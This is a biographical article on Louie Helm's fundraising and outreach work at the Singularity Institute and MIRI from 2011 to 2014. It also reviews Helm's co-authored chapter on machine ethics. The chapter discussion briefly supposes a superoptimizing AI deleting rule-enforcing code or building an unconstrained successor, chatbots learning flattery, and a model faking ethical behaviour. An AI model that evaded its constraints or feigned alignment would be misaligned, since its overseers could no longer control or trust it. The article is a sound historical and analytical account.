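# Louie Helm at the Singularity Institute, 2011–2014: Career, Fundraising Work and Published Views on AI

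## How Louie Helm came to the Singularity Institute, and the posts Helm held

Louie Helm worked in the early 2010s for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that studied the risks from machines more intelligent than people. Helm started as a volunteer, joined the staff in 2011 as Director of Development (a charity's chief fundraiser) and later became Deputy Director. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Public information about Helm's time there comes mostly from newsletters, blog posts and remarks by colleagues, so some dates are known to the month while others are uncertain by a year or more.

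### The institute in 2010 and 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The institute's first stated mission on its tax forms was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 the wording was more cautious. The institute would develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, encourage a research community around it, and otherwise raise humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

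Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from November 2011, told Reddit users in 2012 that it was "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group". The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that the institute had spent its first twelve years largely on building a movement, through the website LessWrong and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The aim was to gather supporters and a pool of people who might later do the research.

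The worry behind the movement was a hypothetical intelligence explosion, in which an AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more capable than people. Designing an AI takes intelligence, so a machine that is good enough at it can produce a better version of itself. That version is also better at designing AI, so the gains compound, perhaps faster than anyone can follow. If the machine's goals are bad for people when this begins, people may not get a second try. Yudkowsky called the alternative Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose makers have designed its goals to be good for humans.

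The technical difficulty is to hold those goals steady while the machine changes everything else about itself. In February 2011, staff described this to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, as the problem of building something that keeps rewriting its own source code but still keeps one overall goal. Muehlhauser split the problem into smaller ones in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, a recording of December 2011. He asked how an agent should make decisions when it can edit the mechanism it decides with, and how its utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, can survive when the agent revises its picture of what the world is made of. He also asked how to make the agent care about the outside world and not just about a reward signal.

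Nobody at the institute was building such a machine in 2011. Staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork, and that a real project, once they had the right team, might cost several million dollars a year. The actual budget was far below that. Karnofsky noted four full-time employees on salaries between about $36,000 and $80,000, spending of around $500,000 a year, and income over the previous year of $500,000 to $700,000, of which the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000. (These were rough figures from a conversation, and both sides agreed to publish them as such.)

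In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that people had asked several times what a donation to the Singularity Institute was worth. It gave two blogs and a talk with the president, Michael Vassar, as its only sources of knowledge about the institute. Eight months later, Karnofsky knew more but was still unconvinced. He accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten human existence and that a friendly one built first would do enormous good, but he doubted the team. He saw few achievements of the sort that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy, and he thought people with rare insight ought to have some. Staff replied that the institute had often changed direction (Yudkowsky had dropped a programming language, Flare, after deciding it solved the wrong problem) and that publishing general advances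 in AI could be dangerous. They also conceded that an outsider was entitled to wait for results.

When asked in that conversation whether more money would lead to more work, staff said that they had no immediate plans for more funding, but about seven months later they had a Director of Development.

### LessWrong and the visiting fellows

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, using his own posts from an older blog, Overcoming Bias, as the first material. The site was about rationality, including how people make mistakes in their reasoning and how they might make fewer. Muehlhauser explained the connection to AI in his video. He argued that people can't learn how to handle an intelligence explosion by trial and error, so they have to reach the right answer before the first experiment, which requires overcoming their ordinary biases. He also thought that a saner public would give the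 work a larger base of support.

In its review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the institute's usual abbreviation) and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

Many of them next joined the visiting fellows programme, which began in June 2009. Volunteers came to the Bay Area for between a week and three months to learn, teach and work on the institute's projects, and the institute covered flights, room and board. They applied by emailing a CV and a few sentences. In early 2011 the fellows were trying to model what "friendliness" in a machine would mean and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe so large shows no sign of other civilisations. Staff told Karnofsky that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and had nearly paid for itself in donations. His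 notes are inconsistent about pay. According to one sentence, all the fellows received $1,500 a month on top of their board, but according to the next, only three named people did. Muehlhauser called himself an unpaid visiting fellow.

That version of the programme was due to end in March 2011, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow from June to mid-August. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. In the same weeks, the institute hired new permanent staff, including Helm.

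### From volunteer to Director of Development

Helm came to the institute from outside academia and the charity world. By Helm's account on LessWrong, Helm had been a highly paid software engineer in the United States and by 2010 was tending bar in the Australian outback. Early in 2011 Helm wrote a career advice post for the site's readers, arguing that such a job could let a young American save more than a stressful $100,000 job at home. Commenters disputed the arithmetic at length. Muehlhauser had helped Helm write the post, so the two were already in touch.

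Muehlhauser was then living in Los Angeles. He assumed that he "wasn't special enough to apply", even for an unpaid fellowship, and at the end of that year he recalled that "Louie Helm had to call me on Skype and talk me into it." He decided that it could not hurt to get in touch. He gives no date for the call, but he says he went from first contact to Executive Director within nine months. The board appointed him in November 2011, so the first contact came no earlier than about February. By April he was an intern. The call therefore most likely took place in early 2011, while Helm was still a volunteer.

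The anecdote suited Muehlhauser's purpose, which was to urge viewers to apply and not to underestimate themselves. But he told it within weeks of his appointment, about someone who now worked for him, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. By this account, Helm recruited the institute's next head months before recruiting was part of Helm's job.

Muehlhauser gave the clearest account of Helm's hiring in the same video, when he answered a viewer who asked whether so many staff changes meant trouble. He said he had been hired as a researcher at the end of summer 2011, after a few months as an intern. At the same time, the institute had hired Helm as Director of Development, after "significant volunteer work" over an even longer period, and Carl Shulman, another long-standing volunteer, as a researcher. Elsewhere Muehlhauser said Helm was hired in September. If Helm had volunteered for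 longer than Muehlhauser had been an intern, Helm's volunteer work must have begun before April 2011. Muehlhauser did not describe that work or say whether Helm had done any of it as a visiting fellow.

By 11 December 2011, eight weeks after that year's Singularity Summit in New York, the institute counted seven staff members: Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Helm, Shulman, Michael Anissimov, Anna Salamon and Amy Willey. Besides donor relations and fundraising, Helm worked on recruiting and operations, and had contributed to some of the research articles then in preparation. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanked Helm, along with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Salamon, Shulman and three others, for their recent research efforts.

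### The new name on old pages

That newsletter makes Helm's posts harder to date because it calls the organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute throughout, and no organisation of that name existed in September 2012. Muehlhauser (2013) announced the change of name on 30 January 2013 in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)*. The old name was easily confused with that of Singularity University, a separate organisation that had bought the Singularity Summit the month before. The new name was easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the institute's turn towards technical research.

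Someone evidently later changed the institute's name in the older posts, though not everywhere. Helm's progress report for January 2012 now describes what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did that month, a year before the institute took that name. One sentence in the April 2012 report has "MIRI staff members" working with an "SI research associate", presumably because the replacement missed the abbreviation. The November 2012 newsletter that Helm posted is addressed to friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the December newsletter he posted is addressed to friends of the Singularity Institute. The transcript of Muehlhauser's 2011 video now gives his email address at intelligence.org, though according to the chronology in Timelines, the institute's website only began to work at that domain in February 2013.

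A post's date and the events it describes are safer evidence of when it was written than the institute's name on the page. A post that mentions "MIRI" may date from 2011, and a job title next to that name may also predate 2013.

### Deputy Director, and the end of Helm's time at MIRI

The later title is known from a single introduction. In a 2014 interview about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics for the science site io9, which Gizmodo reprinted in Australia, the journalist George Dvorsky introduced Helm as Deputy Director of MIRI and Executive Editor of Rockstar Research Magazine. The magazine was Helm's own online publication, so by then Helm had at least one professional project outside the institute. Dvorsky presumably got both titles from Helm or MIRI, and there is little reason to doubt them, but he did not say when Helm had acquired either.

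Helm was still in charge of development in May 2012, so the promotion must have come between then and the interview, nearly two years later. Timelines has no entry for Helm's hiring, promotion or departure, though it lists other staff changes from the same period, including Willey's departure around December 2012 and Anissimov's in January 2013.

The exact date of Helm's departure is unknown. Helm's newest post on MIRI's blog announces that the institute will take part in Silicon Valley Gives, a day of online fundraising for local charities, on 6 May. The listing shows no year, but it was most probably 2014. Helm was presumably still at MIRI that spring.

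| Post or event | Date | How firm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | From before April 2011 | Bounded (inferred) | Muehlhauser |
| Director of Development | From the end of summer 2011 (September) | Exact to the month | Muehlhauser |
| One of seven staff | 11 December 2011 | Exact | The institute's own staff list |
| Deputy Director | From some time after May 2012; in post by 2014 | Bounded | Gizmodo |
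| Departure from MIRI | Not before May 2014 (year probable) | Lower limit only | Helm |
| Work after MIRI | No date | Unknown | None |

No reliable account has turned up that says when Helm left or what Helm did professionally afterwards. Rockstar Research may have continued, but the interview shows only that it existed while Helm was still at MIRI. The two missing dates are most likely to be found in archived copies of MIRI's staff page, since each copy is dated and would show Helm's title at the time. MIRI's newsletters and annual reviews for 2013 to 2015 might also mention a promotion or departure. Its tax filings could help too, because American charities must name their officers and best-paid employees in them, although a deputy director on a modest salary might be in neither group.

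## Raising money and reaching the public, 2011–2014

In May 2012 Muehlhauser posted a list of changes in how the institute was run beneath Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique on LessWrong. According to the list, before September 2011, the month Helm became chief fundraiser, the institute had no donor database, or "a very broken one". It told supporters very little about its work and made no particular effort to use its free advertising from Google. By May 2012 it had addressed all of these problems. Muehlhauser did not say who had made each change, so the list does not show how much Helm contributed.

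### Matching drives

In the summer drive of 2011, backers promised to match every gift dollar for dollar until 31 August, up to $125,000. Helm was one of the named backers, pledging money shortly before he joined the institute's staff. He also dealt with some of the donors. In one appeal, which sought money to help pay for hiring Muehlhauser, anyone who couldn't leave a note with their donation was to email Helm. Gifts then stood at $31,000.

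Suppose a reader gave $100 to this drive. The institute received $200, but the gain from the reader's decision depends on what the backer would otherwise have done. If the backer would have given the full pledge anyway, the gain was $100. If the backer would have kept any unclaimed money, the gain was $200, but only if the drive would otherwise have fallen short of its limit, because in a drive that reached its limit a later donor would have claimed the same match. The expected gain is therefore $100 × (1 + w × s), where w is the chance that the backer would keep unclaimed money and s is the chance that the drive would otherwise fall short. If both chances are 50%, the expected gain is $125.

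There is some reason to think that w was low. The Singularity Institute named eight backers for its 2012 winter drive, which matched gifts up to $115,000 until 5 January 2013. They included Kevin Fischer, who had joined the board that January, and Mihály Barasz, a research associate. People that close to an organisation would probably have given something without a drive. A match may still persuade other donors to give more, or sooner, but there is no way to tell from the totals whether it did.

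Helm promoted the previous winter's drive on LessWrong in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). The post, signed "Louie", listed the year's achievements, including a Singularity Summit in New York with more than 900 people, and the plans for 2012, including another Summit and a simpler website. One commenter pointed out that the Summit roughly broke even, so an extra dollar would not decide whether it took place, and wrote alternative copy for the appeal. Another commenter, a fairly regular donor, had received no email about the drive and learned of it only from the post.

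The drive had reached $40,000 when Muehlhauser wrote the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). In the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), he was still asking for about $30,000 by the 20 February deadline.

In July 2012, Muehlhauser told supporters that fundraising had been a challenge and that one donor had never paid a $46,000 pledge, despite repeated reminders. But fundraising went better that summer than the summer before. The goal for July was $300,000, and the institute announced in its August newsletter, which Helm posted, that it had passed it. Muehlhauser thanked everyone who gave, and no source credits the result to Helm in particular.

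### Silicon Valley Gives

Silicon Valley Gives, a 24-hour fundraiser on 6 May 2014, offered charities more than $250,000 in matching funds and prizes. It differed from the other drives because this money came from sources that, as MIRI (2014) put it, normally wouldn't contribute to MIRI. Helm posted the announcement and served on the four-person planning team with Muehlhauser, long-time supporter Alexei Andreev, and Malo Bourgon, who coordinated the effort.

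The team concentrated on the $2,000 prize awarded every hour to the charity with the most individual donors. The minimum gift was $10, and the same person could give again in the next hour. If forty supporters gave $10 each and won the hour, their $400 brought in another $2,000. *Calling all MIRI supporters for unique May 6 giving*, which ran on MIRI's blog and LessWrong, asked readers to give $10 every hour they were awake. It ranked the hours by how few donors other charities were likely to attract. Supporters abroad were especially useful because they could give while North Americans slept. According to a commenter, the organisers' system at first let each charity win only one hourly prize, and the organisers corrected this after MIRI contacted them.

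MIRI won 21 of the 24 prizes. An update to *MIRI donation collaboration station redux the final push*, a last-hour appeal on LessWrong, put the day's total at about $110,000, including about $50,000 in donations. This is consistent with MIRI's own figure of more than $60,000 in matching and prizes, of which the prizes made up $42,000. MIRI did not win the largest award, $250,000 worth of hardware, software and consulting from Microsoft for the charity with the most donors overall.

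The whole event raised close to $8 million for 674 charities, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *SVGives raises $8 million for nonprofits*. That averages just under $12,000 each, and MIRI raised about nine times as much. Muehlhauser (2014), in *MIRI's June 2014 Newsletter*, called it a big success. The prize money was a much clearer gain for MIRI than a match from its own board members, but for charity as a whole it was mostly a transfer, since another group would have won each $2,000 if MIRI had not.

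| Drive | Sum sought | Latest reported result | Helm's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2011 | $125,000, plus the match | $31,000 partway through | Backer and contact for donors |
| Winter 2011–12 | $100,000 | About $70,000, with weeks to go | Promoted it on LessWrong |
| July 2012 | $300,000 | Goal passed | Posted the newsletter |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000, plus the match | Final total not established | Posted the newsletter |
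| Silicon Valley Gives, May 2014 | No overall target | About $110,000 | Planning team |
| Summer 2014 | $200,000, plus the match | More than $400,000 | None |

The last of these drives closed on 15 August 2014, and MIRI thanked more than 100 donors in *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014). Because the drive reached its matching limit, a single $100 gift probably added only $100 to the total raised.

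Income grew over these years. A commenter on the May 2014 appeal gave MIRI's revenue for 2012 as $1,633,946, more than double what staff had reported to Karnofsky early in 2011. But the institute sold the Summit in 2012, and the figure may include the proceeds.

### Donor records

The donor database is the improvement the sources most clearly credit to Helm. In the December 2011 progress report, Muehlhauser wrote that Helm had finished setting it up that month, with custom code that automatically imported payments from PayPal, Google Checkout and similar services. The database helped the institute see who its supporters were and thank them more easily. Michael Anissimov, the media director, wrote personal notes to hundreds of past donors in December, and in January 2012 he finished thanking everyone who had given in 2011.

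These were basic changes. Muehlhauser remarked that a donor database was straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and he counted it among the changes that had cost very little. But the institute relied on gifts from a small community and needed to know who had given before. The regular donor who heard nothing about the winter drive is a fair example of what it had been getting wrong.

Helm also worked on bookkeeping and accounting in January 2012. The work was still unfinished in July, when Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers. He told a LessWrong reader that the institute could not have its accounts audited until someone had put the books in order, and that putting them in order would require donations.

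### Free advertising from Google

Google gives registered charities an allowance of free search advertising, normally $10,000 a month, which is hard to use in full. Brian Tomasik, a writer on charity and ethics, explains in *Spreading Google Grants with Caution about Counterfactuals* that advertisers bid for each click, and Google ranks the competing ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which depends largely on how often people click on the ad. A charity with dull ads or badly chosen search terms gets few clicks and leaves most of its allowance unspent.

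Helm described MIRI's experience in a February 2014 post replying to Tomasik. He and Kevin Fischer adjusted the ads over several months until they spent the full $10,000 three months in a row. That qualified the institute for a higher tier with a limit of $40,000 a month, which Google later closed to new charities. They spent perhaps 100 hours on the account over the years, and by 2014 it took Helm an hour or less each month.

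The account probably started a few months before late 2011, the date Helm gave. Muehlhauser reported the upgrade in December 2011, after months of adjustments, so the account must have been running by about September. An earlier start would also fit Helm's recollection that he and Fischer did much of the work as volunteers.

The ads produced two-thirds of the traffic to MIRI's website, about 250,000 visitors in six months. Of those, 5,000 read at least one research paper and 500 signed up for the newsletter. Helm most wanted newsletter signups, because they gave MIRI a chance to reach people again. Another 150 went on to the volunteer site, where almost none signed up. A hundred applied to research workshops, and none was qualified.

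Six months of advertising at $40,000 a month comes to $240,000, or about $480 for each of the 500 subscribers. Those figures are from Helm's own post, but he put the price per subscriber at $16 and called it "pretty bad". MIRI paid none of this in cash, and Tomasik suggested valuing a dollar of free advertising at ten cents, which would still make the price $48. The best defence of the scheme is that it took a few hours of Helm's time and added about a thousand newsletter readers a year.

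Helm thought MIRI was unusually badly placed to use such ads because its work was so unfamiliar to most people that a short, striking message was likely to mislead them. He expected animal charities, for example, to do better. He also warned other charities about volunteers. Many had asked for access to the account, some insisting they were excellent at running ads, and then changed none of the campaigns. A paid contractor wrote new ads, but they didn't work. Tomasik came round to a similar view of the programme in September 2015, after running ads for several organisations for a year and a half. None of the organisations had found a major donor or a promising employee that way.

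### Newsletters, and the end of the Summit

Muehlhauser began the monthly progress reports because supporters kept telling him they had no idea what the institute was doing. A newsletter followed in July 2012. Four of that year's issues (July, August, November and December) carry Helm's byline on the institute's blog, but each opens with greetings from the Executive Director, and the December letter is signed "Luke". Helm posted them, but the opinions in the letters are Muehlhauser's.

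In the December issue, the institute announced the largest change in its public work since it founded the Summit in 2006. It had sold the conference to Singularity University and handed rationality training to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, which would raise its own money. Muehlhauser described the change as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers and that the institute needed money to hire them. Most of the proceeds from the sale went into a separate fund for a future Friendly AI team rather than to daily operations.

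This left Helm with less to publicise and a narrower audience to find. The Summit and the training courses had brought people to the institute in person. Now it had mainly the website, the newsletter and the ads, and the workshop applications suggest that ads were a poor way to find mathematicians. The earlier work still helped in May 2014, when MIRI won its hourly prizes by calling on a large, scattered group of people who already cared about it.

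### GiveWell's doubts and the institute's reply

In 2010, before Helm was on the staff, GiveWell did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. A reader objected that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh anything a charity could do for people alive today. Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but that he had no such number for the institute. He compared giving without one to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, answered that people can often be sure a probability is above some low minimum without knowing its exact value. Karnofsky would not name any minimum for the institute's chance of success.

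He repeated his view in January 2012 and also complained that the institute now implied it could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

Karnofsky's critique of May 2012 went much further. He made three main objections to the institute's case:

- Even if a hundred experts had checked the design of a Friendly AI, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment first.
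- The institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries it out. He thought tools much safer and saw no reason why advanced AI could not work that way.
- The institute's theory mattered only if AI arrived in a sudden jump. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

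Karnofsky also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements and its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. A thief had taken $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. (Muehlhauser dated the theft to 2010.) Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably serve the institute's mission better by withholding their money. But he had a good impression of the new leadership, and singled out the Executive Director and the "Development Director" (Helm) as a step forward for their interest in transparency. He added that he had little yet to judge them on. This is the only outside assessment of Helm's work from these years.

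The critique became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong up to that time, according to the Alignment Forum profile page *Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response. Muehlhauser sent him 13,940 words, comprising the list of improvements, a reply by Yudkowsky on tool AI, and his own *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence. He defended its cause by arguing that success with AI might permanently protect humanity from other dangers, whereas success against those dangers would only give humanity more time before AI arrived. Karnofsky answered that the broader the institute made its mission, the more impressive its record would have to be.

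Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about what donations had achieved. Yudkowsky said that the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years, and he listed Helm among the things that had cost money. Muehlhauser replied that many of the fixes were cheap and did not need "an Amy, a Luke, or a Louie". Yudkowsky then explained that he had never been able to run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could. Both points are probably right, since a database costs little but nobody there had built a working one in eleven years.

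Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later funded MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* that they remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research but saw a "nontrivial chance" that it would prove extremely valuable.

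## What Helm argued about AI

Helm's longest published argument about AI is a book chapter written with Muehlhauser. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) argues that nobody yet knows how to state human values precisely enough to give them to a machine far more capable than people. The chapter appears in the Springer book as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". Muehlhauser is the first author and cites several of his own earlier pieces, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Helm's. A 2013 study list and a 2014 interview are better evidence of Helm's own views.

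### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm begin the chapter by explaining why they write of a "machine superoptimizer" rather than a "superintelligence". People think well of intelligence and tend to associate it with honesty and social skill, so they may expect a superintelligent machine to be good as well as capable. Even the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, partly because criminality falls as IQ rises. That correlation comes from human brains and societies, and need not hold for machines. A superoptimizer is very good at achieving its goals in many environments, whatever the goals are. If its goal were to make paperclips, its skill would give it no reason to stop at a sensible number.

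They then ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, when the reader must give it a consistent set of moral principles. The genie will enforce these exactly, everywhere and forever. If the reader has none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that did precisely what its master ordered.

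The genie has two traits, superpower and literalness. It can reshape the world by methods nobody expected, but it recognises only precise instructions and has no common sense to fill the gaps. A catastrophe requires both traits, because a literal genie with little power could do only minor harm, and a powerful one with common sense might ask for clarification.

LessWrong readers had mixed feelings about the term "superoptimizer" and the genie when they commented on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*. One promised to stop using the word "superintelligence", while another found "superoptimizer" over the top. The first reader also thought the genie was forced, since anyone who understood "superoptimizer" would not need it.

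### Testing moral theories

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. To give a machine this goal, a programmer must define pleasure exactly. Muehlhauser and Helm first try a definition from neuroscience, which treats pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine with this definition could alter everyone's brain so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, received as much gloss as possible. A broader definition, which counts any reward signal in any mind, could lead the machine to fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal as high as it could.

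They give no formula, but the arithmetic is simple. Let R be the machine's resources, c the resources needed to run one mind, and p the pleasure that mind feels. The machine can run R/c minds, so total pleasure is R × p/c, and the best kind of mind is the one with the highest p/c. Friendship, knowledge and variety matter only if they raise that ratio. Suppose a human life uses 1,000 units of resources and yields 10 units of pleasure, while a minimal mind replaying one pleasant moment uses 1 unit and yields 5. With a million units of resources, the machine gets 10,000 units of pleasure from people or 5,000,000 from minimal minds.

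Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such worlds as evidence that people value more than pleasure. Most philosophers share the intuition. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 77% of those who answered would refuse to enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that provides any experiences you like, and 13% would accept. A committed hedonist can reply that the majority is mistaken, but someone building a superoptimizer would need to be very sure of that, because there would be no second attempt.

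Negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering, fails more quickly, since the machine could painlessly kill everyone. Satisfying people's desires is also a problematic goal, because each person's preferences are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict. The machine might also find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground than to build a world that suited their present desires.

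Fixed rules do no better. If a rule limits how the machine may pursue its goals but isn't one of them, the machine has a reason to get around it, perhaps by deleting that part of its code or building another machine without it. The programmers would have to outthink a superoptimizer. If the rule is one of the goals, someone has to define its terms. "Do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and defining harm as pain raises the same difficulties as pleasure.

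Muehlhauser and Helm admit that these tests do not prove that every moral theory fails. They list thirteen others that they had no room to examine, including virtue ethics and Kantian deontology, and invite readers to test them. They also concede that nobody can predict exactly what a superoptimizer would do with any given goal.

### Learning from examples, and the tank story

Muehlhauser and Helm also reject letting the machine learn ethics from cases that people have already judged, instead of programming in definitions. The machine may learn an accidental pattern in the cases rather than the principle, and more cases from the same source will not expose the mistake. A superoptimizer would also create situations unlike any in its training.

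They illustrate the danger with a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. It did well on photographs it had not seen before, but failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

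The tank experiment probably never happened. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that almost every detail varied, including whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or a difference in film development. None led back to a report of the experiment. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s. In an email that appears in the LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting after the talk that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Researchers did train a system to recognise tanks for the US Army in those years, but one of them remembered it working well enough for the Army to classify the results.

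Muehlhauser and Helm had reason to warn readers that the story might not be true, but their chapter doesn't. Jeff Kaufman noted in *Detecting Tanks* that a 1992 paper by Dreyfus calls the story a "legend", although Dreyfus left the word out of a book published the same year. Yudkowsky retold it in 2008 as a parable that might or might not be fact.

The chapter's point about accidental patterns holds without the tank story. In 2016, as Branwen describes, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. The chapter's wider lesson, that a machine's goals "must be explicit to be safe", is weaker. Even if the tank story were true, it would show only that training data can mislead, and Muehlhauser and Helm had just spent several pages showing how explicit goals go wrong.

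### How well people know their own values

Muehlhauser and Helm use evidence from psychology to support their claim that values are hard to specify. In one study, researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes used sleight of hand to give the other one, and asked people to explain their choice. Very few people noticed the swap, and many explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. They gave reasons such as "I like her smile", even when the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

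The study is good evidence that people invent reasons for their choices. It is weaker evidence that they don't know what they value, because choosing between two strangers' faces matters very little. Someone who fails to notice the swap can still be quite sure that they don't want to spend eternity lying on the ground. But a programmer who relied on people's own explanations of their values would be using some invented ones, which is nearly enough to support the chapter's argument.

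Muehlhauser and Helm also find some hope in neuroscience. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things. A "model-free" system repeats whatever worked before, while a "model-based" one evaluates actions by their likely results. If people choose inconsistently because the cruder model-free system sometimes overrides the other, researchers might be able to recover a more consistent set of values from the model-based system alone. Muehlhauser and Helm present this only as a preliminary step.

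### Value extrapolation

Muehlhauser and Helm prefer an approach they call value extrapolation. They suggest giving the machine the values people would hold if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. The approach starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. For example, someone may want cake and also wish not to want it. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The method would involve finding the points on which people's extrapolated wishes agree.

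The approach leaves room for moral progress. A machine programmed with the values of 1800 would have enforced them forever, but one that extrapolated from those values might have found that people would reject slavery if they knew more. Extrapolation may also remove contradictions within one person's values and bring different people's values closer together.

Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they do not know which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to start from or how far those values would converge. They also do not know whether a computer could carry out the process in a reasonable time and without unacceptable harm, or whether a machine would keep the resulting values as it improved itself. One reader of a draft complained that they spent a long time on the problem and very little on solutions. In the final version, solutions take up about four of the seventeen pages.

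They also never applied their own test to extrapolation. A machine that takes instructions literally would need exact definitions of "knew more" and "the people we wished we were", which are at least as vague as "harm". The best reply is that a process for revising values, unlike a fixed list, can correct some early mistakes, but a mistake in the process itself might never be noticed.

The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú's commentary on the chapter, printed in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), is hostile. He accepts the term "superoptimizer" but says that there is "not a single concept, line or idea related to ethics" that he can accept. He argues that ethics has no universal foundations, because each community builds its code on different basic concepts, and that a creature's body shapes what it feels and wants. He concludes that machines with different bodies would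 have their own ethics.

The first objection is serious for coherent extrapolated volition, which needs some agreement, though the authors had already listed convergence among their open questions. The point about bodies partly supports their view, since they also deny that a powerful machine would share human values by default. It counts against them only if having a body constrains a mind's values so much that no programmer could give a machine human ones.

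### The genie after language models

Muehlhauser and Helm described common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind might lack. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from text. A good model can explain, for example, why someone who asks for an end to suffering does not want everyone dead.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should change their minds in light of this. He reasoned that a model whose judgements of good and bad outcomes closely match those of humans already contains something like the specification of human values that had seemed so hard to write. He expected Yudkowsky and two colleagues to reply that the difficulty was always to make a machine care about human values, not merely understand them, because a machine can predict exactly what people would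 approve of and still pursue something else.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never treated understanding as the whole problem. He was more optimistic in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, might be faking its ethical behaviour, but he thought it more likely that good behaviour generalises, as other things models learn do. He added that this did not show that machines smarter than people would be easy to align.

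The chapter's premise that machines are literal is wrong if it means that a machine can understand only precise instructions. But Muehlhauser and Helm also wrote that common sense would not guide how a machine pursued its goals. This may still prove true, because a system can understand what its makers meant and still act on what they rewarded. Text also mainly records the values people express now, so a model that imitates it does not supply the values Muehlhauser and Helm were looking for, which are the ones people would hold after much more reflection.

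Developers have since adopted the method that the chapter rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. No one has to define "better". This works well enough for everyday use, but the worry about accidental patterns still applies. If the people choosing tend to prefer flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter. Nobody has tried the method on a machine as powerful as the one the chapter imagines.

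### Helm on Asimov's Three Laws

In a 2014 interview for io9, Helm gave a blunter version of the case against rules. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In Gizmodo's reprint of the interview, Helm argues that the laws are "inherently adversarial", that they rest on a flawed ethical theory, that researchers reject them, and that they fail even in fiction.

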